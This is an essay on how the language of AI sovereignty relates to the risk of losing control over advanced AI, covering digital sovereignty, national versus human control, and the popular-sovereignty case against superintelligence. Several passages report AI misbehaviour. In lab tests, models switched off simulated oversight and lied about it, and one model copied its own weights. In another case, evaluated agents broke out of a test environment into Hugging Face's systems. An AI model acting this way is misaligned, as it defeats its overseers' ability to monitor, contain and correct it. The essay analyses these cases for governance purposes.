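# Sovereignty Language and Loss of Control over Advanced AI

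## What sovereignty and loss of control mean in AI policy

In political theory and international law, sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory. Since about 2010, governments have extended the term from land to computer networks, then to data, and recently to artificial intelligence. In AI policy, governments, campaigners and scholars, especially in Europe and the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), now use it to express two fears. The first is that a country will depend on a few foreign companies, most of them American or Chinese, for essential technology. The second is that humans will lose control of AI systems, whoever owns them.

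Some of the ambiguity predates AI, because "supreme authority" leaves open where the authority comes from. Thomas Hobbes wanted a single undivided power because he thought social order impossible without one. John Locke made rule limited and answerable to the governed, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau placed sovereignty in the general will of the people. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a preprint by two employees of the consultancy Accenture, applies these positions to AI: Hobbes would favour systems under state control, Locke regulated systems, and Rousseau decisions shared among government, business and civil society. The comparison is loose, and Rousseau might have objected to giving business a share. But the tradition of Locke and Rousseau also gives sovereignty a second meaning that matters for AI. This is popular sovereignty, the principle that political authority comes from the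 people, who must be able to authorise and revoke it. A ministry could control every AI system in the country and still not meet that standard if the public never agreed to what the systems do and has no way to withdraw its agreement.

### Who claims digital sovereignty, and over what

Digital sovereignty is the claim that a state, community or person should decide about the data, infrastructure and software they depend on. A dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic illustrates the idea. Health authorities wanted phone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people, but the apps worked badly, partly because the phones' operating systems stopped closed apps from sending Bluetooth signals. In May 2020 Apple and Google released a shared interface that got round this problem, but they set the condition that no health authority could use it to build a central database of infections. Britain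 and Germany accepted the companies' terms. France found them too restrictive for its health policy and built its own app.

In *Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence*, Roberts (2024) thinks that most writing on digital sovereignty records who controls a technology but leaves out whether they have any right to. He would reserve the word "sovereignty" for authority, meaning legitimate control, and test legitimacy by whether the people affected consent. Their consent can come from having a part in the decision, through votes, transparency and accountability, or from a rule serving public needs well. Large technology companies control a great deal of AI, but they give people little part in their decisions and it is doubtful that they serve public needs well, so Roberts calls them only "quasi-sovereigns".

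Roberts distinguishes scholars who think only states can be sovereign, since only states have supreme authority over a territory, from those who also include companies, citizens, civil society organisations and Indigenous peoples. Companies get the most attention because they already do several of a state's jobs. The other non-state groups get less, which Roberts attributes to their small influence over the technology. Their claims can differ in kind from a government's. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford HAI, a research institute for human-centred AI, gives the example of Māori data governance, which treats data as a shared cultural asset under the community's guardianship, to be used with the community's consent. A company that says it wants AI sovereignty usually wants to run models on its own machines and avoid being tied to one vendor. Stanford HAI regards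 many of these meanings as incompatible.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) brings together the main reviews of how the term "sovereignty" is used. Hummel and colleagues reviewed 341 publications on data sovereignty and found that the debate centred on meaningful control, with disagreement over who should have it, over what, and in the name of which values. Fratini and colleagues reviewed 271 peer-reviewed articles and identified four models: rights-based, market-oriented, centralisation and state-based. They judged that none combined broad coverage with the ability to keep up with technological and political change. Tran hand-picked the paper's own corpus of 72 references, and no record of the searches survives, so the corpus is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each one is.

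As for what people claim authority over, Roberts borrows a list of layers that runs from rare minerals through chips, networks, cloud computing and AI algorithms to apps and the phone in someone's hand. AI sovereignty, or sovereign AI, is digital sovereignty applied to this list: authority over the chips, data, models and rules a country relies on. Singh and Sengupta go as far as writing it down as a sum,

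$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N,$$

where D, C, M and N are a country's capacities, each between 0 and 1, in data, compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), models and norms. The weights w add up to one. Spending raises each capacity steeply at first and then less and less, and control over models gets an extra lift from data and compute multiplied together, so a government that buys chips but has no data to train on gains little from that term. The weights are policy choices, which means that two governments with identical assets can have different scores because one of them cares more about local language and law. Tran objects to any single score for this reason: it would hide the differences among the claims. Another gap matters more here. None of the four terms measures whether anybody could stop a model that misbehaves.

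The main practical dispute is how much of the list a country must hold. Stanford HAI distinguishes a hard version, in which every component is domestic, from a soft one, in which the government keeps some strategic control and regulatory leverage over what it imports. The hard version is too expensive for most countries, and the soft one may give them false confidence, since the foreign vendor still has more power. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that help a country make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure. It concludes that almost no country could supply the whole list itself, and it recommends "managed interdependence", meaning alliances, several suppliers, and technical standards that make it easier to switch. Brookings in Washington and CEPS in Brussels, the think tanks that produced the study,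 both disclose donations from Google, Meta, Microsoft, and either Amazon or its cloud business. These companies have an obvious interest in countries continuing to buy abroad. The argument about cost does not depend on those donors, though, and Stanford HAI makes much the same one.

### How the term reached AI

In a 2010 white paper, China's government classed the internet as key national infrastructure under its own jurisdiction, rejecting the view of many 1990s enthusiasts that the internet lay beyond the reach of states. The paper tied this claim to internet security, which included control of public opinion. In 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan submitted a code of conduct to the United Nations General Assembly that called internet policy "the sovereign right of states". *The sovereignty trap*, a 2024 essay from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab),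 traces the later Chinese term "cyber-sovereignty" to this period.

Democracies adopted the vocabulary of sovereignty for different reasons. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that showed how widely the agency collected data from the internet, including data held by American companies. Foreign jurisdiction over citizens' data then became a concern for European governments, not only for lawyers. In February 2020 Ursula von der Leyen's European Commission made technological sovereignty a theme of its digital strategy. Tanner and colleagues describe the European idea as wider than the Chinese one because it includes the choice and agency of society as a whole, not just the state. The two vocabularies are similar enough to cause embarrassment, and some governments have avoided the word "sovereignty". Denmark's strategy for technology diplomacy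 does not use it, and the United States under President Biden offered "digital solidarity" as an alternative.

The term "sovereign AI" became common in 2023 and 2024, partly because Nvidia, the American chip designer, promoted it to governments it hoped to sell chips to. Earlier sovereignty policies dealt mostly with online content and cross-border data, whereas Tanner and colleagues describe the newer ones as dealing with dependence on chips, cloud services and models supplied by others. The word "sovereignty" remains vague. Stanford HAI's researchers note that this vagueness helped states rally support for very different programmes, gave authoritarian governments a respectable name for censorship, and more often than not "produced much debate with little action".

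### What loss of control means

The term "loss of control" has a more technical origin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The word "anyone's" excludes cases where a foreign company controls a system and the host government does not. The condition about regaining control excludes brief failures, such as a chatbot threatening a user or an agent misbehaving for a weekend before engineers shut it down.

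The experts say that loss of control would require three conditions together. AI systems would need capabilities such as long-range planning, deception and evading monitoring. They would also need a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, either because somebody instructed them to or because they are misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of their developers, users or society. And people would have to deploy them with enough access and permission to do damage, for instance in power grids or cloud platforms.

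Loss of control could be sudden or gradual, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one experts draw between active and passive forms. In an active scenario, AI systems undermine oversight, for example by disabling monitors or copying themselves to servers their developers cannot reach. In a passive one, people hand over more and more decisions, without any system rebelling, until they can no longer take them back. Passive loss is slow almost by definition, but active loss may be quick or slow, and the report's experts say only that scenarios vary in how fast they unfold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* favours the gradual view, with models exerting influence in social and economic life and in decision-making. The American institute's *Q&A* (2026) on the study uses Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." This is a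 judgement about plausible paths, since there is no record of past cases to count. The two fears in sovereignty talk are also closest when loss of control is gradual. A government that has let a foreign model run its benefits system for ten years may be unable to leave the supplier or to overrule the model, and officials could easily describe both problems in the same words.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that much about the risk remains unknown. Some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible because they expect that systems will never become capable enough or that monitors will catch them in time. Others think human extinction is possible. These experts disagree about future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. There is no agreed threshold at which a system becomes dangerous enough to require mandatory safeguards,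 and no reliable way to tell whether laboratory findings will scale up. When the report came out in February 2026, those findings were real but crude. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and in at least one experiment a model had copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. According to the report, such abilities did not appear consistently in deployment, and systems still lacked the persistence that loss of control would require.

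That assessment of current systems dates from before the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body set up by the UN General Assembly, reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if the situation is reversible. People halted the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the earlier report's definition, but it arguably meets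 the panel's. The stricter definition is more useful for reasoning because it distinguishes an alarming episode from a permanent loss of control. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that systems will stay controllable.

### Coalitions or races

Control over AI also matters to states because companies and governments that expect a lasting advantage from being early may cut back on safeguards that take time or money, a risk the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses under deployment. An AI race is a contest in which states or firms speed up development or relax safeguards for fear that others will get ahead. The opposite is a safety coalition, in which states, organisations or publics jointly accept limits on AI development, or inspection of it, to reduce catastrophic risk. The question is whether the language of sovereignty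 encourages AI races or safety coalitions.

Sovereignty language could push governments towards cooperation on loss of control or away from it. If sovereignty means a people's right to govern itself, and losing control of AI threatens that right, governments that care about sovereignty have a motive to bind themselves to joint rules, even if this limits their freedom of action. If it means having a model and a data centre of one's own, the same governments have a motive to build faster and to see foreign inspectors as intruders. DFRLab's essayists lean towards the second view and warn that national initiatives built on sovereignty may weaken collective governance and make efforts to reduce risk less effective. However, they argue from the history of internet governance, and they wrote before most of the programmes they worried about had produced anything to examine. Tanner and colleagues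 leave open how countries should reconcile AI sovereignty with cooperation on safety. Sovereignty language may also have little effect, with governments doing what money, security and alarm would have made them do anyway.

Three things are observable: the remedies a text proposes, the money behind a policy, and the commitments governments sign. A strategy that invokes sovereignty may propose domestic chips, a joint inspectorate, or both. The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million in funding. In September 2026, on the margins of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The signatories also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI.

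None of these alone shows that the language caused anything. A text reflects what its writers want or what they think will win support. A ministry may decide to build a data centre and only later justify it in terms of "sovereignty", because the word appeals to both security hawks and advocates of regional development. Drawing on studies of national AI strategies, Tran similarly concludes that ethical vocabulary in a strategy is not by itself evidence that affected people can influence decisions.

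Spending is hard to interpret because different motives can lead to the same spending. Britain set up its unit for growth and national security, and a government might fund both without using the word "sovereign". A budget line also doesn't show whether the chips will be used to train a rival model or to test someone else's model for dangerous behaviour.

Signatures are harder to fake, but the reasons for them are just as hard to interpret. The 22-country declaration came on the same day as the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach, so fear explains it at least as well as sovereignty language does. Finland and Norway led the declaration. Neither has a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI systems of the day), so they gave up little by promising restraint. The United States and China, which dominate the field, made a smaller commitment that month. They agreed to exchange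 views on AI risks and open a channel for reporting incidents, but did not agree to slow development, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

Better tests would compare similar states that do and do not use sovereignty language, or check whether the language appeared before or after the budget. Researchers can also run an experiment in which two groups read the same proposal, with the word "sovereignty" included for only one group. This isolates the effect of the word cleanly, but survey respondents seldom write budgets or sign declarations.

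## National control of AI and human control over AI compared

Officials who promise to keep control of AI may mean either national control or human control. National control is a state's ability to decide which AI systems people build, use or switch off in its territory. Human control is the ability of at least some people, whatever their country, to direct, correct and stop an AI system. A country can have one without the other, and each of the four possible combinations has a recent example.

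| | People could direct or stop the system | The system went past the limits people had set |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at home | Saudi Arabia's language model ALLaM, on a government cloud | OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face, seen from the United States |
| Authority abroad | Anthropic's most advanced models, seen from allied countries that lost them in June 2026 | Agents that took unsanctioned actions during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute |

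ALLaM, an Arabic language model, comes closer to the sovereign ideal than most national projects. Singh and Sengupta describe it as running on DEEM, a cloud for public bodies that the Saudi data and AI authority operates, so a Saudi agency decides what the model is for and can take it offline. National control and human control coincide here, but ownership probably does little to explain the human control, because a model that mostly answers questions in Arabic will stay off once switched off, even if its owner is American.

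In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. For the UK, this was a failure of national control, but human control still worked, though crudely, because the models stopped after people gave an order.

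The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company under American law, so the United States had about as much national control as a state can have. OpenAI believed it was testing the agents in an isolated environment, but they obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue". They argue that the models followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the failures were human because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and had not isolated the environment properly. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't change how the case is classified, since the limits that people had set still failed to hold.

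Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that American and Chinese companies build, and it has skilled staff and model access that most countries lack. Even so, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Neither these events nor the Hugging Face case was a permanent loss of control, but they show that limits can fail under both domestic and foreign authority, even among people whose job is to look for such failures.

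Most writing on AI sovereignty treats states and companies as the only rivals for authority. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, add autonomous AI agents as possible decision-makers whose goals may conflict with those of the organisations that created them. They compare these agents to bureaucracies and corporations, whose goals don't quite match those of the people inside them. If they are right, moving a system from foreign to domestic ownership takes power from the foreign owner but does not reduce the power of the AI agents.

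### From ownership to control

People who confuse national control with human control seldom write the inference down, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A ministry or national company owns the system.
2. The owner has the legal right to decide what the system does.
3. Whoever has the right to decide can make the decision take effect.
4. So the nation controls the system.

Ownership may not even give an organisation a legal right to control its AI, because organisations often own less than they think. Infosecurity Magazine describes a hypothetical organisation that hosts its AI on domestic servers at great expense but runs a closed model under licence. The vendor chose the training data and can end the licence, after which the organisation must delete its copy. A second hypothetical organisation rents a foreign cloud but tests the model itself, keeps its own audit records and encryption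 keys, and employs people who could correct a bad decision or replace the system. According to the magazine, the second organisation has more control. That seems right, provided its tests can find the faults that matter.

The more serious mistake is to assume that the right to make decisions about a system brings the power to make them take effect. To have that power, the owner must be able to see what the system is doing, get an order through to it, and have it change its behaviour in response. Domestic ownership can help with the first two because it removes a foreign supplier who might withhold information or refuse orders, but it does not make the system respond. A model that hides its behaviour from monitors, or that its developers do not know how to correct, is as much of a problem for a domestic owner as for a foreign one.

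Foreign ownership can take away a region's control of AI, which is partly why it sounds plausible that domestic ownership confers control. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that a region may have the physical capacity to run AI and still be unable to use it if outsiders own or govern the computers and networks. But owning the infrastructure gives a region access to AI without ensuring that people can control what the AI does.

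Oil-producing countries faced a similar problem in the twentieth century, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. In the 1970s, new forms of contract replaced the old concessions and, on paper, moved ownership and control towards the producing states. But those states still had limited access to the companies' operations and limited capacity to scrutinise them, so they risked having only "token authority". The parallel applies to whether a government can monitor and direct an AI system, but not to whether the system responds, because a company may hide its operations from a government but oil does not. Yew and colleagues also concede that oil companies came to buy a resource, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one.

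Companies that sell hardware have no reason to correct the inference. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urges every country to "own the production of their own intelligence", and the company defines sovereign AI as AI that a country produces with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country could meet that definition with a model that nobody there knows how to correct. Eric Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, criticises a "politics of possession" that values a system for being "ours". His essay on Southeast Asia, *The Sovereignty Trap*, is separate from DFRLab's piece of the same title. He thinks bargaining power in procurement, independent testing and interoperable public systems may give a government far more control than a nationally branded model. He bases this on the region's shortage of compute and capital and does not compare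 actual programmes, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Texts that slide between the two

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) comes close to separating national control of AI from human control over it, but then joins them again. Cruzes works for Ciena, a maker of optical networking equipment, but writes in a personal capacity. He distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system, decide according to local conditions, check the decision and carry it out. A country that owns a data centre but relies on a foreign vendor to monitor it has only legal sovereignty. This is a good, though limited, correction of the inference from ownership to control. But to turn legal sovereignty into operational sovereignty, Cruzes would have AI agents do much of the work of running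 the data centre.

In his design, sensors report continuously on computing, power, cooling and network traffic. Specialised agents for each area propose actions, such as moving a workload to another site, and a coordinating layer checks whether the proposals are compatible. A digital twin, a simulation of the physical infrastructure, then tests each action, and only those that pass go ahead. Large language models may turn an operator's wishes into objectives and explain decisions, but may not act directly. If the coordinating layer finds no acceptable action, it refers the problem to a human operator, who can relax one of the constraints.

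These precautions are sensible, and the foreseeable accidents, such as overheated racks and broken power contracts, are far less serious than the disasters that worry safety researchers. But the arrangement is sovereign because the data, the simulation and the rules are all local. That doesn't ensure human control, which decreases as the agents take over. Cruzes describes oversight as continuous under manual operation, triggered by exceptions under rule-based automation, and triggered by escalation under agents. He also writes that higher autonomy does not come from reducing human oversight, which is hard to reconcile with that comparison.

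The software in this design also determines when to call the human operator. Cruzes identifies model drift, in which the simulation gradually stops matching the real site, as a main way agentic control can fail, and he warns that the operator may not notice. The simulation could then approve a harmful action, and the system would detect no conflict to escalate. He proposes continually comparing the simulation's predictions with measurements and recalibrating it, but the automated loop would do most of that work too. Srivastava and Bullock distinguish between the sovereignty states seek over AI and the sovereignty they seek through AI, by using it to govern. Cruzes's design offers sovereignty through AI, but only to the extent that humans control the system.

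Definitions can also conflate the two kinds of control in a single phrase. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi et al., 2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern important systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over "data, compute, model adaptation, and safety controls". Autonomy over safety controls lets a country choose them, but it may choose controls that don't work, or remove them. The paper cites Singh and Sengupta for the definition and describes the fourth pillar of their framework, norms, as including safety protocols. Singh and Sengupta define that pillar as embedding local languages, values and cultural priorities, although they later count India's planned AI safety institute towards it.

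Singh and Sengupta come closer to discussing human control elsewhere. They take from the jurist Carl Schmitt the idea that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the rules in a crisis, and ask who has the authority to override an AI system in a high-stakes decision. They also ask whether this requires an independent regulator or whether governments and companies can do it. Who has this authority matters, but human control also requires that the override work.

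Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, lists AI safety frameworks as the last of eight layers of sovereignty, after layers such as data, models, computing capacity and energy. He defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, "thus retaining self-determination, agency, and control over such systems". It is a large assumption that this capacity leads to control. Understanding is the part of the definition that matters most for human control, and even the companies that build frontier models only partly understand them. Belli would judge a sovereignty project by whether it increases the country's ability to make independent choices, reduces lock-in, and preserves openness without creating new vulnerabilities. A project could meet all these criteria before anyone had checked whether the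 system could be stopped.

Some of these claims are at least partly right. *Sovereign AI for 6G* (2025), a paper on future mobile networks, credits national autonomy with reducing foreign surveillance, monopolistic influence and loss of regulatory oversight. The claim about foreign surveillance follows fairly directly from national autonomy. Oversight improves only if the regulator can inspect a domestic supplier more thoroughly than a foreign one, which depends on the regulator's staff and how much the government wants the supplier to succeed.

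"Sovereignty" can also refer to human control over AI. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes AI safety as preserving "human sovereignty" over irreversible decisions, critical resources and the ability of systems to expand themselves. Humans can keep this control whichever state owns the system. The risk it addresses is a passive loss of control, in which authority gradually shifts to the most efficient system. A ministry that read "sovereignty" in the national sense might respond by concentrating those powers in one domestic system, which would be nearly the opposite of the paper's advice never to let irreversible power come from a single opaque point.

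### Whether oversight depends on national control

National control and human control of AI are related because the people who direct, correct and stop AI systems work under a government's law. A state that has skilled staff, jurisdiction over a developer and access to its models can demand test results, order changes and have a system shut down, while a dependent state can only ask. On this view, national control is a precondition of oversight, and a country that wants a say over dangerous AI should first make sure that some of it falls under its own law.

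The best evidence for this comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have economic or regulatory weight but host no frontier developer. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every system that companies build on it inherits them. None of the twenty has authority over the place where frontier training happens. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on what they find. Prohibitions concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm, which is a poor approach to a loss of control that could be impossible to reverse.

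The European Union complicates the argument because it hosts no frontier developer either, yet it is the only one of the twenty to impose a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Its authority comes from a market that companies want to sell in, which a small country cannot copy alone. The extent of that authority is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that delays have weakened the EU's AI Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. They also discuss conflicting work on whether companies will change their models to satisfy Europe or only supply extra documents to European customers.

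The sample also includes no jurisdiction with a frontier developer, so it cannot show that hosting one improves oversight. A comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite gives some reason to doubt that it does. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, passed a frontier AI law in 2025. A study of that law and the EU's act found gaps that recur across the twenty jurisdictions in the sample, such as no duty to report near misses and no way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these gaps do not result from lacking a frontier developer.

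Jurisdiction is also not enough on its own because, as Tran points out, regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. He uses "authoritative corrigibility" to mean that evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to require a response and carry out the correction. AI safety researchers use "corrigible" differently, to describe a system that lets people correct it. Oversight needs both, because a fault will remain if the agency that owns the model ignores its own testers or if the model resists correction.

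The state must also be able to function without the system. Tran writes that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, and retraining staff. He is discussing dependence on suppliers, but the same difficulties would deter a government from shutting down its own system.

Dependent states have more control than the precondition argument implies, at least within their own borders. Woodward and Rogoyski regard much of the near-term cyber risk as a matter of containment and deployment, and any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. A Portuguese hospital can restrict an American AI agent's access and disconnect it, but it cannot retrain the model or shut down an agent that attacks it from a data centre in another country. Those steps require somebody with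 authority over the developer or the data centre, so the precondition argument holds for correction at the source but only weakly for containment.

Against the argument stands the fact that each new developer is another place where control can fail. Suppose that $n$ national projects each have the same independent chance $p$ of a serious containment failure in a given year. The chance of at least one failure is

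$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one loss of control is about 2 per cent with two projects and about 18 per cent with twenty. These figures are only illustrative because nobody knows $p$, which competition may raise if projects cut safeguards to keep up. But for anyone whose main fear is loss of control, national oversight would have to improve substantially to offset a tenfold increase in the number of developers.

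The calculation matters only if the new projects are capable enough to be dangerous, and most will not be. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, two of the stronger developers outside the United States and China, both fall below the compute threshold that Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. A government that trains a modest model in its national language adds little to the risk.

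Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, could weaken this reassurance. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison overstates the gap between K3 and the versions customers use. A national project that starts from such a model gets much of the capability without paying for the training, and possibly without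 hiring many safety staff.

Having fewer developers would make some risks worse. If most of the world runs on two or three models, a fault in one of them would affect many countries at once. Using more suppliers limits that damage, but it does not protect against a system that escapes from its developer and attacks others. The case for concentration is therefore strongest for the most capable systems and fairly weak for everyday ones.

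Domestic ownership can also shield a project from outside inspection. A government that funds a national model, hopes to profit from it and regulates it has a conflict of interest, and it can present foreign inspectors as a threat to the nation. Schwab and colleagues report Leicht's view that international instruments cannot bind the US federal government because that government treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. If he is right, the state with the most national control is also among the hardest to inspect. Orlowski expects a milder version of this problem in Southeast Asia, where possessive ideas of sovereignty may create suspicion of the cooperation that would make the region more resilient.

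A national AI project can also be shielded from its own government. Yew and colleagues observe that Nvidia sells "sovereign AI" to governments and "self-sovereign AI" to companies, and promotes the corporate version partly as help for those facing government scrutiny. A domestic company could therefore buy AI to protect itself from its own country's regulator.

Whether ownership has this effect depends on what the owner lets outsiders see. British and American testers could publish their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot launched it, despite the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, because a company that wants customers has to let people use its model. A government that built a model for its own ministries or armed forces would not need customers, and outsiders would probably hear about a control failure only if the government told them or the system reached their networks.

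## The argument from popular sovereignty

A government that hides its AI models from foreign inspectors usually hides them from its own citizens too, and the principle of popular sovereignty gives those citizens grounds to object. Some campaigners and scholars have built an argument on this principle against superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In full, it runs as follows:

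1. Authority over a people's future comes from the people, who must be able to authorise and revoke it.
2. Building superintelligence could end their power to decide, including their power to revoke.
3. Nobody may take such a decision for the people unless they have authorised it.
4. So nobody may build superintelligence without the people's consent.

*AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, makes nearly the same case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most tasks. It starts from the claim that the people are sovereign in a democracy. It adds that AGI's arrival is a choice, and that it is "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few people at very few companies to be making it.

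It is less self-evident than that, because companies often change everyone's lives without a vote, as they did with smartphones. The second premise makes superintelligence different. A society that regrets smartphones can still regulate them, but one that has lost control of its AI systems may be unable to correct the mistake.

### Locke, Rousseau and the all-affected principle

John Locke held that governments have their power in trust and that the people can take it back. A legislature, he argued, may not pass its law-making power to anyone else, because the people only lent it. On this view, a parliament could not hand its authority to a company or a machine, however capable. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further and thought that sovereignty could not be transferred at all, and that a people that simply promised to obey would stop being a people.

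Locke and Rousseau both thought that nobody could validly consent to their own enslavement, which creates a difficulty for the argument. If superintelligence were certain to end self-government, a vote in favour would be invalid, and the first two premises would support a permanent ban whatever the majority wanted. Consent matters only if the loss of self-government is only a risk, which people might reasonably accept once it was small enough.

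The third source is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Medieval lawyers and kings used a version of it, "what touches all, all should approve," which they took from a Roman rule about guardians. Locke and Rousseau were concerned with the members of one political community, but the all-affected principle applies across borders, and superintelligence could affect everybody.

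*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) collects democratic theory's answers to the objection that a superintelligent system could govern better than people do. For John Rawls, power is legitimate only if reasons accessible to all citizens can justify its exercise, which is hard for a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups deliberating together outperform individual experts, however capable. Her argument is the most vulnerable here, because the evidence for it comes from human experts. Rawls's and Christiano's arguments would hold even if the system were always right.

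### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released a mass petition supporting the argument. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban on building superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and once the project has "strong public buy-in".

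The statement's signatories include people who seldom appear on the same list, among them Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed. Other signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, two prominent American evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the list had eight Nobel laureates and almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. The total on the statement's website later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most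 of the famous names are American, British or Canadian, although the statement makes its demand on behalf of humanity.

"Buy-in" is a weaker word than consent. The statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a majority would be "strong", or whether a poll, a parliament or a referendum should settle it. Its supporters also interpret it differently in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's account of the launch. Bengio asks for the public to have a much stronger say. Russell describes the text as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out the buy-in condition. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complains that no AI developer has asked humanity whether this is acceptable and adds "We did", although the institute's poll was of Americans.

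*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute and many of the same people endorsed in March, repeats the buy-in clause and also requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". Because this requirement covers governments, a state laboratory building superintelligence in secret would violate it, even though the laboratory would satisfy most definitions of AI sovereignty. The declaration also calls for off-switches and for limits on systems that resist shutdown. American trade unions, including the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed it alongside conservative Christian groups.

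Neither text bases its argument on the word "sovereignty". Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, does use it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, where he warns that superintelligent systems could undermine "the sovereignty of every nation". But he means the security of states, and he proposes an international prohibition without a consent clause.

Bills introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 take a similar approach. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that they would pause the training of systems above a computing threshold until a federal review process existed, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Congress could still vote to lift the permanent ban, so it is less strict relative to the statement than it appears. Because the people's representatives would impose the ban and could lift it,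 the bills arguably contain a clearer consent procedure than the petition does. Both bills were still in committee at the time of the article.

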